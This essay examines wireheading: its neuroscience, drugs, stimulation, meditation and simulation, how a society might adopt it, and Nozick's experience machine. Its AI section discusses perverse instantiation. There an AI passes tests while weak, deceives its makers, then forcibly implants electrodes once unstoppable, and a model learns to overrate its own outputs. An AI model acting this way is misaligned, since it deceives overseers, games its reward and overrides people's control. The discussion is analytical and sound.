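The usual explanation for why the brain resists being happy all the time is evolutionary. An animal that stayed contented after one good meal would have no reason to look for the next. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, a web page by the philosopher David Pearce, says that happy, unanxious creatures on the African savannah typically got "outbred or eaten or both". Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, suggest that wild animals cannot reward themselves for nothing because any species that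 could do so has died out. Nobody can test these explanations directly, but they make the brain's resistance less surprising.

### Drugs

Recreational drugs alter the chemical signals between brain cells. Opioids weaken the signals that normally restrain dopamine-releasing cells, and they act on the receptors that seem to matter most for liking. Cocaine blocks the protein that clears dopamine away, so the dopamine stays active longer. Amphetamines do the same and trigger extra dopamine release.

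Pearce writes that rats and monkeys with unlimited access to heroin still eat and sleep, while those with unlimited access to cocaine do almost nothing except press the lever that delivers the drug, lose up to 40 per cent of their weight and die within a month. This is roughly what one would expect if cocaine mainly produces wanting and heroin produces more liking.

Neither drug makes anyone happy for long, because users build up tolerance and feel low afterwards. One way around this might be to prevent only the low. *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that common antidepressants do something like this, but also dull strong pleasures. Psychedelics don't seem to cause craving or withdrawal, but they can bring on extreme suffering instead of bliss. Tolerance to LSD also builds up within days, so nobody could stay happy on a daily dose.

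A pleasure drug that keeps working however often people take it exists only in fiction. The best-known example is soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a drug that lets people escape reality without a hangover. A real version would have to be a chemical the brain never adjusts to, or be taken with a second drug that stops the adjustment, and nobody knows whether either is possible.

### Electrical stimulation

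An electric current makes brain cells fire directly, which appears to avoid tolerance. Pearce claims that stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls", and *Wireheading Done Right* makes the same claim about the nucleus accumbens. A plausible reason is that much of drug tolerance happens at the receptors. When a drug floods a cell's receptors, the cell removes some of them or makes them less sensitive, so the next dose has less effect. A current can make the cell fire regardless of the state of its receptors. But cells further along the pathway still receive chemical signals and could adapt to them, so this can only be part of the explanation.

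The evidence that brain stimulation "never palls" is also weaker than it sounds. Valenstein and Beer's rat evidently still wanted the current after 20 days, but we can't tell from its presses whether it still liked the current. Rats with septal electrodes slowed down or stopped pressing. Portenoy's patient kept tampering with her device to get a stronger current, as someone with growing tolerance would.

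The best long-term evidence in people comes from a different illness, severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule deep brain stimulation*, a study from 2026, followed 30 patients with electrodes in or beside the nucleus accumbens for 3 to 21 years. After one year, 15 had improved by at least 35 per cent, and 14 of them still met that standard at their latest check. Another eight reached it later. So the effect of stimulating this part of the brain can last for years. However, the researchers measured obsessions and compulsions, and a treatment could keep relieving those without giving any pleasure.

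Surgeons have also implanted electrodes in people with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. One target is the medial forebrain bundle, the same nerve fibres that were stimulated in the rats that starved. The patients have no lever, and their doctors set the current. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) reports that about half of 275 patients in a recent meta-analysis counted as long-term responders, but that no regulator has yet approved the treatment. A large American trial of another target has begun, and a European trial is aimed at getting approval for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle.

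*Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, a review, gives similar figures, with 48 per cent of patients responding in the long term and 35 per cent recovering more or less completely. Both sets of figures probably include many of the same people, since few have ever had the operation. However, patients with the current on improved at largely the same pace as patients who received a sham treatment, so some of the benefit may come from hope, close medical attention or the ordinary ups and downs of the illness. But a few patients relapsed when their batteries ran down and got better when doctors replaced the batteries, which is hard to explain if the current does nothing.

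The implants seem to bring slow recovery rather than bliss. By the review's estimate, it took about 21 months for half the patients to respond. Runia, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression*, went back through patients' charts and found improvement in every group of symptoms, including the loss of pleasure. Like an effective antidepressant, an implant may therefore let events affect mood again, which wouldn't be wireheading.

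Stimulation for pleasure would be technically similar to this but expensive. Turchin and Denkenberger put the price of the surgery at 30,000 to 50,000 dollars. Cheaper methods send magnetic fields, weak currents or ultrasound through the skull, but the reward centres are deep in the brain and hard to reach from outside. Turchin and Denkenberger speculate that many coils, aimed using brain scans and AI, could together shape a field that hits only the right spot, but nobody has built such a device.

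### Changing the set point

Genetic change could raise *m*, the set point itself. Some people are born with a high set point, so a brain can stay in a good mood for decades. The hard part is finding the genes responsible and changing them safely.

The most famous clue comes from a British woman named Jo Cameron. At 66, she had a hand operation in Inverness that is normally very painful afterwards, but her pain score was 0 out of 10 and she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. Her doctors learned that her past cuts, burns and broken wrist had also been painless, and that she often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

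*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traced this to two genetic differences. FAAH is an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related chemicals. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, feels less pain than most people but more than she does. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally.

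When she was 70, she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. But the questionnaires list symptoms, so a score of zero shows only that she had none of them. Nobody measured how much pleasure she feels, or how far her mood drops when something sad happens. Her cheerfulness may also have nothing to do with the mutation, since plenty of people are cheerful without it. However, people with other FAAH variants do tend to show less anxiety.

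Still, her case is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise the set point. If the extra anandamide is what keeps her calm, her brain has not cancelled the effect in about seventy years, whereas brains cancel the effect of a drug in weeks. Her condition also had drawbacks. She had burned herself repeatedly, a hip joint had degenerated badly without hurting, and she had long tended to forget words mid-sentence.

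Scientists have copied the deletion in cells but not in people. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch of DNA out of human kidney cells roughly halved the activity of the FAAH gene. FAAH-OUT normally keeps the neighbouring FAAH gene active. Without it, chemical tags build up on the start of the FAAH gene and reduce its activity. The deletion also removes a short stretch of DNA that boosts the gene. Drug companies have tried for twenty years to get the same result by blocking the FAAH enzyme, but no such drug has reached patients. One candidate caused fatal brain damage in a trial, apparently because it acted on other targets too.

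Gene editing in living animals has got a little further with pain. *CRISPR*, a review of the technique for anaesthetists, describes an experiment in which researchers injected mice near the spinal cord with a tool that turns down a different pain gene without cutting it. The mice showed less pain in three kinds of test and no side effects. James Cox, a geneticist who worked on Cameron's DNA, thinks that gene therapy for human pain is possible in theory but will be too expensive for most people for some years. He also asks, in remarks reported in Kauno diena's *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning signal. Editing genes to improve mood is further off, because many genes affect mood and nobody knows which edits would reliably make a person happier.

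### Bliss through concentration

Some meditators say they can produce intense happiness at will, without equipment, by entering the jhanas, a sequence of eight states of absorption that Buddhists have described for more than two thousand years. The meditator concentrates, usually on her breath, until her attention is steady. In the first jhana she feels strong bodily pleasure, and in the second a calmer joy. The third brings contentment and the fourth equanimity. The last four have names like "infinite space" and "nothingness", and pleasure is no longer their main feature.

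Jhana fits the narrow definition of wireheading fairly well, since the meditator becomes happy through concentration alone, without anything good happening to her. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) tested whether jhana also involves the brain's reward system. They scanned a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. In the second jhana, which he compared to opening a birthday present and finding what he had wished for, his nucleus accumbens, part of that system, was more active than at rest. Regions that handle movement, sight and hearing were quieter, so he was probably not rocking himself into a trance or picturing happy memories. The increase in the nucleus accumbens was only moderate, and Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a small reward signal feels enormous when the rest of the brain is quiet.

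Jhana also may not cause tolerance. Meditators report that with practice they reach the same state faster and with less effort, and that they have no withdrawal symptoms when they stop. But these are only reports, and in the one man Hagerty and colleagues scanned, activity in the nucleus accumbens fell after the second jhana and was below its resting level by the fifth. They think his brain may have temporarily run low on the relevant chemicals.

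Larger studies have appeared only recently. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 meditators who had practiced for an average of about 20,500 hours, or seven years at eight hours a day. The meditators took about 34 minutes to go through all eight jhanas. For comparison, they also recalled the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives. During jhana, activity at nearby points was less synchronized in the front of the brain than during these tasks, and more synchronized in the visual areas at the back. The meditators rated their own bliss, contentment and equanimity afterwards.

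Hagerty and colleagues found more activity than usual in part of one man's orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that responds to rewards, but these scans showed less in the group of 20. The teams measured different things, so both results may be right, but the claim that jhana works by activating the reward system still rests on data from one man.

Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation*, tried to tell the states apart by computer, using scans of the same 20 people and one other meditator. Across 19 comparisons, each between two states, the computer was right about 66 per cent of the time on average. It did best at distinguishing the first jhana from the sixth, at 74 per cent. The scans therefore contain some information about what the meditators report, but nobody could yet use one to check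 whether a particular person is in bliss.

*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) compared jhana with ordinary mindfulness of breathing in ten experienced meditators on a ten-day retreat. The meditators said their senses faded in jhana, yet their brains' automatic response to an unexpected tone became larger. So outside events may still register in the brain while making little difference to how the meditator feels.

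None of these studies followed the meditators into daily life. They show that a few highly trained people can enter blissful states repeatedly, but not that anyone can live in one. Reaching these states may take less training than it seems. *My Week at the Buzzy Meditation Retreat That Promises Bliss on Demand* (Bajekal, 2024) describes a visit to Jhourney, a start-up that claims its retreats can help participants reach the jhanas. Yang and colleagues also suggest using magnetic stimulation or ultrasound to help people get there, which would make meditation hard to distinguish from stimulating the brain with an electrode.

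### Simulated experience

A simulation changes what reaches the senses without altering the brain itself. The person is happy because she seems to be winning a prize or walking through a beautiful city. Her brain still works normally, so the hedonic treadmill still applies, and she would presumably get as used to a simulated palace as to a real one. The simulation's designers could keep inventing new pleasures, or make her struggle for them so that she enjoys them more. But to keep her happiness far above its set point permanently, they would probably have to change her brain as well.

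A simulation that could fool every sense for years is still fiction, and video games are the nearest thing to it today. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a well-designed game score can give intense pleasure without acting on the brain directly, and that a few people have died after playing for days and ignoring their bodily needs. They also cite *The Final Circle of Paradise*, a novel by the Strugatsky brothers about an electronic drug that anyone can build from an ordinary radio. Its hallucinations are so pleasant and realistic that users don't want to come back, and they die of exhaustion.

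### Editing a digital mind

Suppose a computer could copy a person's brain closely enough to think and feel as she does. Making her happier would then mean changing numbers in a program. A faithful copy would include tolerance and the set point, but an editor could switch off the adjustments that cause tolerance, or raise the set point and leave everything else alone. If an edit went wrong, he could restore an earlier version. He could also remove her grief, her doubts about the edit or her wish to have it undone as easily as he raised her mood.

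No digital mind exists, and people disagree about whether a computer could feel anything. Engineers can already change the reward number in a learning system, but a higher number isn't evidence that the system feels pleasure. Editing a digital mind would pose a similar problem, because the editor would need to know which numbers in the program correspond to enjoyment. A wrong guess might produce someone who says she is blissful but isn't happy.

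### How the methods differ

"Wireheading" is a loose name for all these states. Strictly, it doesn't cover a raised set point that leaves mood responsive, or a simulation that works only through the senses, but people who argue about wireheading usually have at least one of these states in mind. Some of the answers below are guesses, because nobody has yet lived in most of them.

| Method | Does mood still respond to events? | Does the person hold false beliefs? | Can they act, and choose to stop? |
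|---|---|---|---|
| Constant current in a pleasure site | Hardly, if the current is strong | Not if it gives a plain glow; yes if it gives a sense of achievement | Liking alone may leave them passive; added wanting may leave them unable to stop |
| Drug high | Less than usual until it wears off | Usually not, though some drugs cause delusions | Often active, but addiction makes stopping hard |
| Raised genetic set point | Probably, around a higher level | No | They can act normally, but cannot yet reverse the change |
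| Jhana | Little during absorption, normally afterwards | No | They do little else meanwhile, but can end it at will |
| Simulated experience | Yes, to simulated events | Yes, unless they know it is a simulation | They act inside it, and can leave only if there is an exit they know about |
| Edited digital mind | As the editor decides | As the editor decides | As the editor decides |

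## How could a whole society come to be wireheaded?

Wireheading a whole society would take either near-universal consent or a great deal of force. People might choose it one at a time because it was cheap and felt wonderful. An AI system instructed to make people happy might do it to them. Or a government might wirehead its citizens because it decided that bliss was the best thing it could give them.

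### One person at a time

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that technology keeps making intense pleasure stronger, cheaper and easier to get, and that people may respond by giving up work, having fewer children and neglecting their health. Societies have coped with new pleasures before, either by banning them or building customs around milder versions, as the French did with wine. But customs take a long time to form, and vodka devastated northern native peoples who had no customs for drinking it. Turchin and Denkenberger fear the next pleasures will arrive too fast for anyone to adapt, perhaps between 2028 and 2048.

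Most addictions never spread far enough to threaten a civilization. A "super-drug" that could do so would have to be easy to make and use, and it would spread most easily if it consisted only of know-how, which police can't seize. The choking game, in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high, already works this way. It killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. A super-drug would also give its users a reason to recruit their friends. The first dose would look as harmless as a prescribed painkiller, each dose would make a larger one tempting, and the damage would appear only after the habit had spread.

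Some of the technologies that could wirehead a society already exist separately. In 2015 researchers engineered a yeast that makes the opioid hydrocodone, so people might one day brew opioids at home. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine brain implants that users can reposition, and they expect users to move them closer and closer to the reward pathways. They also imagine a gut bacterium that produces a euphoric drug and spreads because its carriers are happy to share it. These scenarios are speculative, and Turchin and Denkenberger think it very unlikely that such technology could cause human extinction on its own. They describe a slow decline, with fewer births and more overdoses, in a society where many people have no job and live on a basic income.

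Tomasik reports a friend's remark that society is moving "somewhat" toward wireheading. Turchin and Denkenberger cite him for the stronger view that humanity as a whole is heading for global wireheading. The friend's examples include junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control, which satisfy people's desires without helping them survive or gain power. That standard is broad enough to include listening to a string quartet. The examples show that people enjoy many kinds of pleasure, but hardly that they would give up everything else for it.

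Turchin and Denkenberger concede that most people never try hard drugs, even though they know about them and could obtain them. This is good evidence that people can resist intense pleasure, but weaker evidence that they would refuse a wireheading implant. Someone who refuses heroin may be doing so to avoid addiction, overdose and trouble with the police, and might accept an implant that carried none of those risks.

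Tomasik offers a reason why she might still refuse. A person usually cares about more than her own happiness, so he writes what a parent is trying to maximize, her "utility", roughly as

*utility = 1 × my happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness*

and adds further terms for siblings, a spouse and friends, and for values such as justice and knowledge. Suppose that a mother and her two children are each at 6 on a scale of 10, which makes 12 in total. A wire would take her to 10, but her children would lose their mother and drop to 1 each. The total would fall to 11, so she says no. She would be perfectly content after the operation, but she makes the decision with the values she has before it.

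By the same sum, she might change her mind if her children fared better. With a good nanny, they might drop only to 4, making the total 14. If they got wires too, the total would be 20. Her family ties would then give her a reason to accept the wire, and whole families or towns might choose it together. Her other values, such as knowledge, would still count against it.

Even if few people became wireheads each year, their numbers could add up, because wireheads don't come back. If 1% of the remaining adults became wireheads each year, about a third of adults would be wireheads after 40 years, leaving aside births and deaths. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Kaufman imagines this starting with rich people who save enough to pay for their care and then plug in as a special kind of retirement. The price falls as the practice becomes more popular. That seems a more likely beginning than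 a drug epidemic, since people would give up only the last part of their lives.

### An AI that was told to make people happy

An AI system could wirehead a society without slowly persuading people to accept it. The debate about this possibility goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which proposed making powerful AI safe by giving it love for all humans instead of a set of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewarded it and human unhappiness punished it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions to guide its behavior. Hibbard himself warned that a machine that simply maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths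 of unhappy people, because that raises the average. He therefore wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought the plan would be fatal anyway. In a May 2003 exchange, preserved in the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he objected that the machine could meet its goal by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary euphoric drug, which would wirehead humanity. It could also meet its goal by replacing humanity with quintillions of tiny mannequins, leaving nobody to be happy. The machine would appear to work well while it was too weak to replace anyone.

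Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would develop a much richer idea of happiness. It would learn to associate happiness with family, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared such a mind to a baby, who at first loves its mother for milk and warmth but comes to value her in many other ways. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

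Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued again in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter in which Hibbard's machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, since a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard added that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognize human expressions better than people do.

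Yudkowsky answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that "the AI *is* the code", so nobody hands it the code to check for mistakes. An early AI can't make trillions of smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smiley faces will outnumber its makers' frowns.

Hibbard had by then revised his plan so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness, and agreement from the people it recognized would reinforce the updates. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. The revision may well rule out smiley faces, because they can't agree to anything, but it does less to rule out wireheading, because people on euphoride would probably agree that they were happy.

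### From the instruction to the electrodes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It occurs when an AI does what its makers asked, but in a way they never considered and would hate. The idea is far older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares it to the stories of King Midas and of genies who grant wishes too literally.

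An article that the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published about the book follows Bostrom's examples. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces in a permanent grin. The programmers could forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, but then it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. They could ask it to make people happy instead, and it could put electrodes in everyone's pleasure centres and leave the current on. Filled out a little, the story runs like this:

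1. Engineers want people to be happy and give the AI a goal that stands for happiness, such as a high reading on some measure of mood.
2. The AI looks for whatever raises the measure most. It doesn't share the human habits of thought that would stop a person from considering brain surgery for everyone.
3. Better jobs and kinder neighbours raise the measure slowly, and people get used to them. Electrodes raise it at once and keep it high.
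4. While the AI is weak, people would stop it from implanting anything, so it helps them in ordinary ways and passes every test.
5. When nobody can stop it any longer, it implants the electrodes.

Each step depends on an assumption. The AI must pursue its measure without limit, and nothing else it learned in training can outweigh that. It must be able to plan around its makers and eventually overpower them. Electrodes must also be able to satisfy the measure. If the measure tracked brain activity linked to wanting, the AI could achieve a perfect score while leaving billions of people craving more stimulation.

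### Would a clever system know better?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story makes no sense. His title refers to an article in which the writer Gary Marcus imagined a computer that maximizes pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. (Dopamine seems to drive wanting more than liking, so the drip might not work.) In another version, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, and he finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

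His main argument begins with the claim that a very intelligent machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its evidence is incomplete and it has to stop thinking at some point. Suppose the programmers tell it that they didn't intend the drip and that a design fault must have led it to the plan. For the scenario to continue, the machine has to reply that it doesn't care. It would then know that it is fallible while treating this one conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls that attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction, and that a machine designed this way would notice the problem and modify itself to be safer.

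He also thinks his opponents have the wrong kind of machine in mind. They picture a logical system with an explicit goal and a number to maximize, but nobody had built one that came close to human ability. The world's seven billion or so people were working examples of another kind of intelligence. In a human brain, many weak constraints together determine a decision, so one badly worded goal can't easily take over.

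Bostrom had already considered the objection that a superintelligence would know its programmers didn't want this. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, in a passage that the IEET article quotes. But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Their intentions would matter to it only as a means to that goal. For example, it might pretend to share them until it was too strong to switch off.

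This answers Loosemore's charge of contradiction. A fallible machine might doubt whether electrodes really raise its measure of happiness, and it should listen to evidence that they don't. But the programmers are questioning whether they chose the right measure. People are in the same position with respect to evolution. Tomasik notes that humans are "in rebellion" against the goal of reproduction that their genes, loosely speaking, had for them. A biologist can understand why sex is pleasant and still use contraception without being illogical.

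Loosemore is more convincing on a narrower point. Yudkowsky warns that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine programmed to check its plans with them first would rewire them before checking. A rule to ask first is different from a goal of getting approval, and only the goal gives the machine a reason to tamper with the people who answer. So the dispute depends on which one engineers can actually build in. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Loosemore's essay adds that the drip and the smiley faces are only illustrations, and that a designer who blocks every disaster she can think of may still miss others.

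### What language models add

The language models of 2025 and 2026 have settled part of this argument. If someone asks a current model how to make everyone on Earth happy, it will normally talk about health, poverty and friendship, and it can explain why electrodes would be a terrible reading of the request. That is close to the rich idea of happiness that Hibbard predicted, and it appeared well before any machine could control a galaxy. In Bostrom's story, the AI already has its final goal when it works out what its makers meant, so it uses that knowledge only to serve the goal, deceiving them if necessary. But a language model learns what people ordinarily mean by happiness from the text it reads, before its developers train it to behave in a particular way. The developers can therefore draw on that understanding when they reward the model for doing what they meant. Language models are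 also neural networks with no single line of code that states their goal, so they look more like Loosemore's second kind of machine than his first.

It is harder to tell whether they care. A model's sensible answer about electrodes is evidence of what it knows, but a system hiding its aims would give the same answer. Training can also reward the wrong thing, as it did when Africa and Ting's model learned to give its own poor summaries nearly perfect grades. That was a small, harmless version of the first three steps from instruction to electrodes. It did not include the last two, in which the AI waits and then takes over.

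*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need a system that follows instructions safely and rejects "options for rogue behavior", and that small flaws in its motives would matter less than in the relentless maximizer of these stories, which they shouldn't be trying to build. Overall, the literal-minded genie looks less likely than it did in 2014, but an AI that learns to please people by whatever measure its training happened to reward is still quite plausible.

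The same result could also come about without any misunderstanding. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people who had a powerful AI would ask it to improve each situation a little, and then a little more, until they asked only for more pleasant experiences. Boredom could push them the same way once there were no problems left to solve. An obedient AI that understood them perfectly would not prevent this, because it would be giving them what they asked for.

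### Bliss as public policy

A society could also choose wireheading deliberately. People who think that happiness is all that matters could reason that a society should produce as much happiness as it can, and that direct methods are the most efficient. Kaufman suggests that if wireheading became cheap and pleasant enough, a charity that paid for it might increase happiness more per dollar than the best charities that reduce suffering. A government could reason the same way and would have a larger budget.

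Pearce's page *Wirehead Hedonism* describes a programme on this scale, the abolitionist project. It would use biotechnology to end suffering, first by redesigning human brains and eventually by rewriting the genomes of all vertebrates and re-engineering the global ecosystem. He expects ideology to be a bigger obstacle than science, because people have learned to justify mental pain. Ending suffering is a different aim from permanent bliss, and much easier to support. But a state with the tools to end suffering would have most of what it needed to create permanent bliss, and a later government might go further than Pearce would.

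A policy of wireheading the population would need officials who accept hedonism or something close to it. They would need a reliable way to tell liking from wanting, so that they didn't fill the country with addicts who only looked contented. They would also have to decide what to do about people who refuse. If the government only offered the wire, it would be subsidizing individual choice, and the mother with two children could still say no. To impose it, the government would need enough force to operate on millions of unwilling people, or an AI to do it for them. Turchin and Denkenberger open their paper with lines from a Victor Argonov opera that express the temptation: trillions of souls can't achieve happiness by themselves, and "Who else but us can give it to them?"

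### Who would look after the wireheads?

A passive wirehead needs food, cleaning, medical care and electricity for decades. In Kaufman's retirement scheme, other people provide all this for money, which works only while enough people stay unplugged. If one worker could produce everything that he and ten wireheads needed, at most ten people in eleven could plug in. Well before that point, labour would become scarce and the price of care would rise. People would also have to raise children, or there would soon be no workers.

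Machines could remove this limit, but then every life would depend on them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI running the whole world might find out how to set its own reward to the maximum and stop doing useful work, and its robots and medical implants might stop too. Wireheads who felt wonderful whatever happened might starve without being alarmed, while people living ordinary lives would at least notice and try to grow food.

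The problem is much smaller for people with a raised set point whose moods still respond to events. They could work, bring up children and repair the machines themselves, so their society would need no attendants. However, they wouldn't count as wireheads on the narrow definition.

### Would those who refuse take over?

If wireheads have no children, later generations will all descend from other people. Suppose 99 per cent of humanity plugs in and the other one per cent, about 80 million people, refuses. If the refusers' numbers then grow by one per cent a year, they will reach eight billion in about 460 years. At two per cent a year, it would take about 230 years.

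For this to happen, enough of their children must also refuse. If couples in a community average three surviving children, each generation is about one and a half times as large as the last, and the community keeps growing as long as fewer than a third of the children choose wireheading. That looks achievable for a group with strong customs against it. If some people are born with less taste for such pleasures, they will become more common with each generation. Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to favour minds that follow rules about what they ought to do over minds that chase rewards, and Tomasik expects creatures that wirehead to lose out to competitors that don't.

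For the same reason, wireheading is a poor explanation for why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations. It might explain why one civilization, or most of its members, never travelled to the stars. But a single group that refused to wirehead could still go, so the explanation works only if every such group in every civilization failed.

But selection takes generations, and Turchin and Denkenberger mainly worry that humanity may not have that long. If most people plugged in within twenty years, the economy could collapse long before the refusers had enough grandchildren to replace them. Selection also needs refusers who are free to live differently. Under individual choice there would almost certainly be some, and they would end up in control of the land, the power stations and the helpless wireheaded people. An AI that wireheaded everyone by force would leave no refusers and could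 prevent any from appearing. This route would therefore produce the most durable wireheaded society if the AI kept working, but it also rests on the most doubtful assumptions.

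## Does it matter if happiness has no connection with reality?

Suppose a wireheaded society ran smoothly, and nobody starved or wanted to leave. Many people would still think its members were missing something, because their happiness would have nothing to do with what was going on around them. The most famous argument for this view is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about the experience machine.

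### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines "superduper neuropsychologists" who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. In fact she is floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences in advance, from a large library if she is short of ideas. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the experiences for the next two years. In the tank, she thinks it is all really happening.

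Nozick rules out some easy reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out for their sake, and he tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines. A few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't count for much against a lifetime of bliss. He then asks readers whether they would plug in, and expects them to say no.

Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but he says someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, so he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine limits its user to a world made by human beings, where she can't make contact with anything deeper. This will probably worry a religious reader more than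 one who doubts that anything deeper exists.

Nozick then imagines further machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" could first turn the user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, but he thinks nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. A "result machine" could bring about in the world whatever she would have brought about herself. Something still seems to be missing, and he suggests this is because the machines live people's lives for them. Perhaps people want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

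Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and the user goes in for the rest of her life. He now asks whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, as it should be if all that matters is how a life feels from the inside. Preferring the machine to some other life wouldn't settle this, since almost anyone would choose it over a life of torture.

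In his best example from the later book, which involves no machine, Nozick asks what parents would wish for their children. Imagine a daughter who is proud of her paintings, though the critics who praise them laugh at her behind her back. Her husband has secret affairs, and her children secretly detest her. She never finds out and is happy until she dies. Few parents would call this a wonderful life. Nozick's explanation is that she wants to be loved and admired, not only to feel that she is, and that she takes pleasure in these things because she thinks they are true.

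He also writes that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that its importance is why people desire it. Someone with no interest in reality would therefore still lose something by plugging in. This makes the machine a problem for desire-satisfaction theories as well as for hedonism, since desire-satisfaction theories imply that the machine is ideal for anyone who wants only what it offers.

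Nozick doesn't object to short visits to the experience machine, which might be pleasant or even teach the visitor something. He thinks plugging in would be less objectionable, though still objectionable, if everyone floated in the same tank and shared one illusion.

### The argument in steps

Philosophers came to treat the machine as the end of hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Dan Weijers has listed 28 scholars who call it a successful refutation. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

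1. If only experience matters to how well a person's life goes, then a lifetime in the machine is the best life for her, or ties for best.
2. Most people who think about the machine judge that plugging in would not be best.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself. *(Most critics attack this step.)*
4. Therefore experience is not all that matters, and hedonism is false.

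Inferring what is good for people from what they prefer needs defending, because people can want something that has no value in itself. Most people want to be wealthy, but someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks that Nozick never meant to argue from people's choices. On his reading, imagining the choice only helps readers notice what they already find obvious, that plugging in wouldn't be best for anyone. This reading clears Nozick of a bad inference, but critics can still ask why people find it obvious. If the reason is that they fear being in a tank, the feeling is no guide to what is good.

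One hedonist, Fred Feldman, disputes the first step instead. In his version of hedonism, a pleasure taken in something true adds more to a life than an equal pleasure taken in something false. He can therefore agree with Nozick about the deceived daughter and remain a kind of hedonist, though a stricter hedonist would say that he is valuing truth as well as pleasure.

### Is a wirehead in the same position?

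The user of Nozick's experience machine is wrong about nearly everything, including her beliefs that she has written a novel and that her friends exist. The mathematician with a false sense of achievement is in much the same position. But a wirehead who feels only a plain, warm contentment need not be wrong about anything. She therefore has little in common with the daughter whose family despises her, and Feldman's discount for false pleasures doesn't apply to her contentment.

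Nozick objected that an experience machine would limit people to a man-made world. This objection hardly applies to a contented wirehead, because she still sees and hears the real world. She can see the same sky as everyone else, though like many people who aren't wireheads, she may never bother to look at it.

His point about doing things applies if the wire leaves her passive. She isn't under the illusion that she is writing a novel, but she isn't writing one either, and if she once wanted to, she has given that up. The point wouldn't apply to a wirehead who kept working.

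The "blob" objection applies better to a passive wirehead than to the person in the tank. Bramble suggests that a machine could offer its user better options and let her choose among them. She could then be brave or cowardly in a simulated fire, and kind or cruel to people she believed were real. A wirehead in constant bliss has nothing to fear and no reason to choose one thing over another, so it is hard to say what courage would mean for her.

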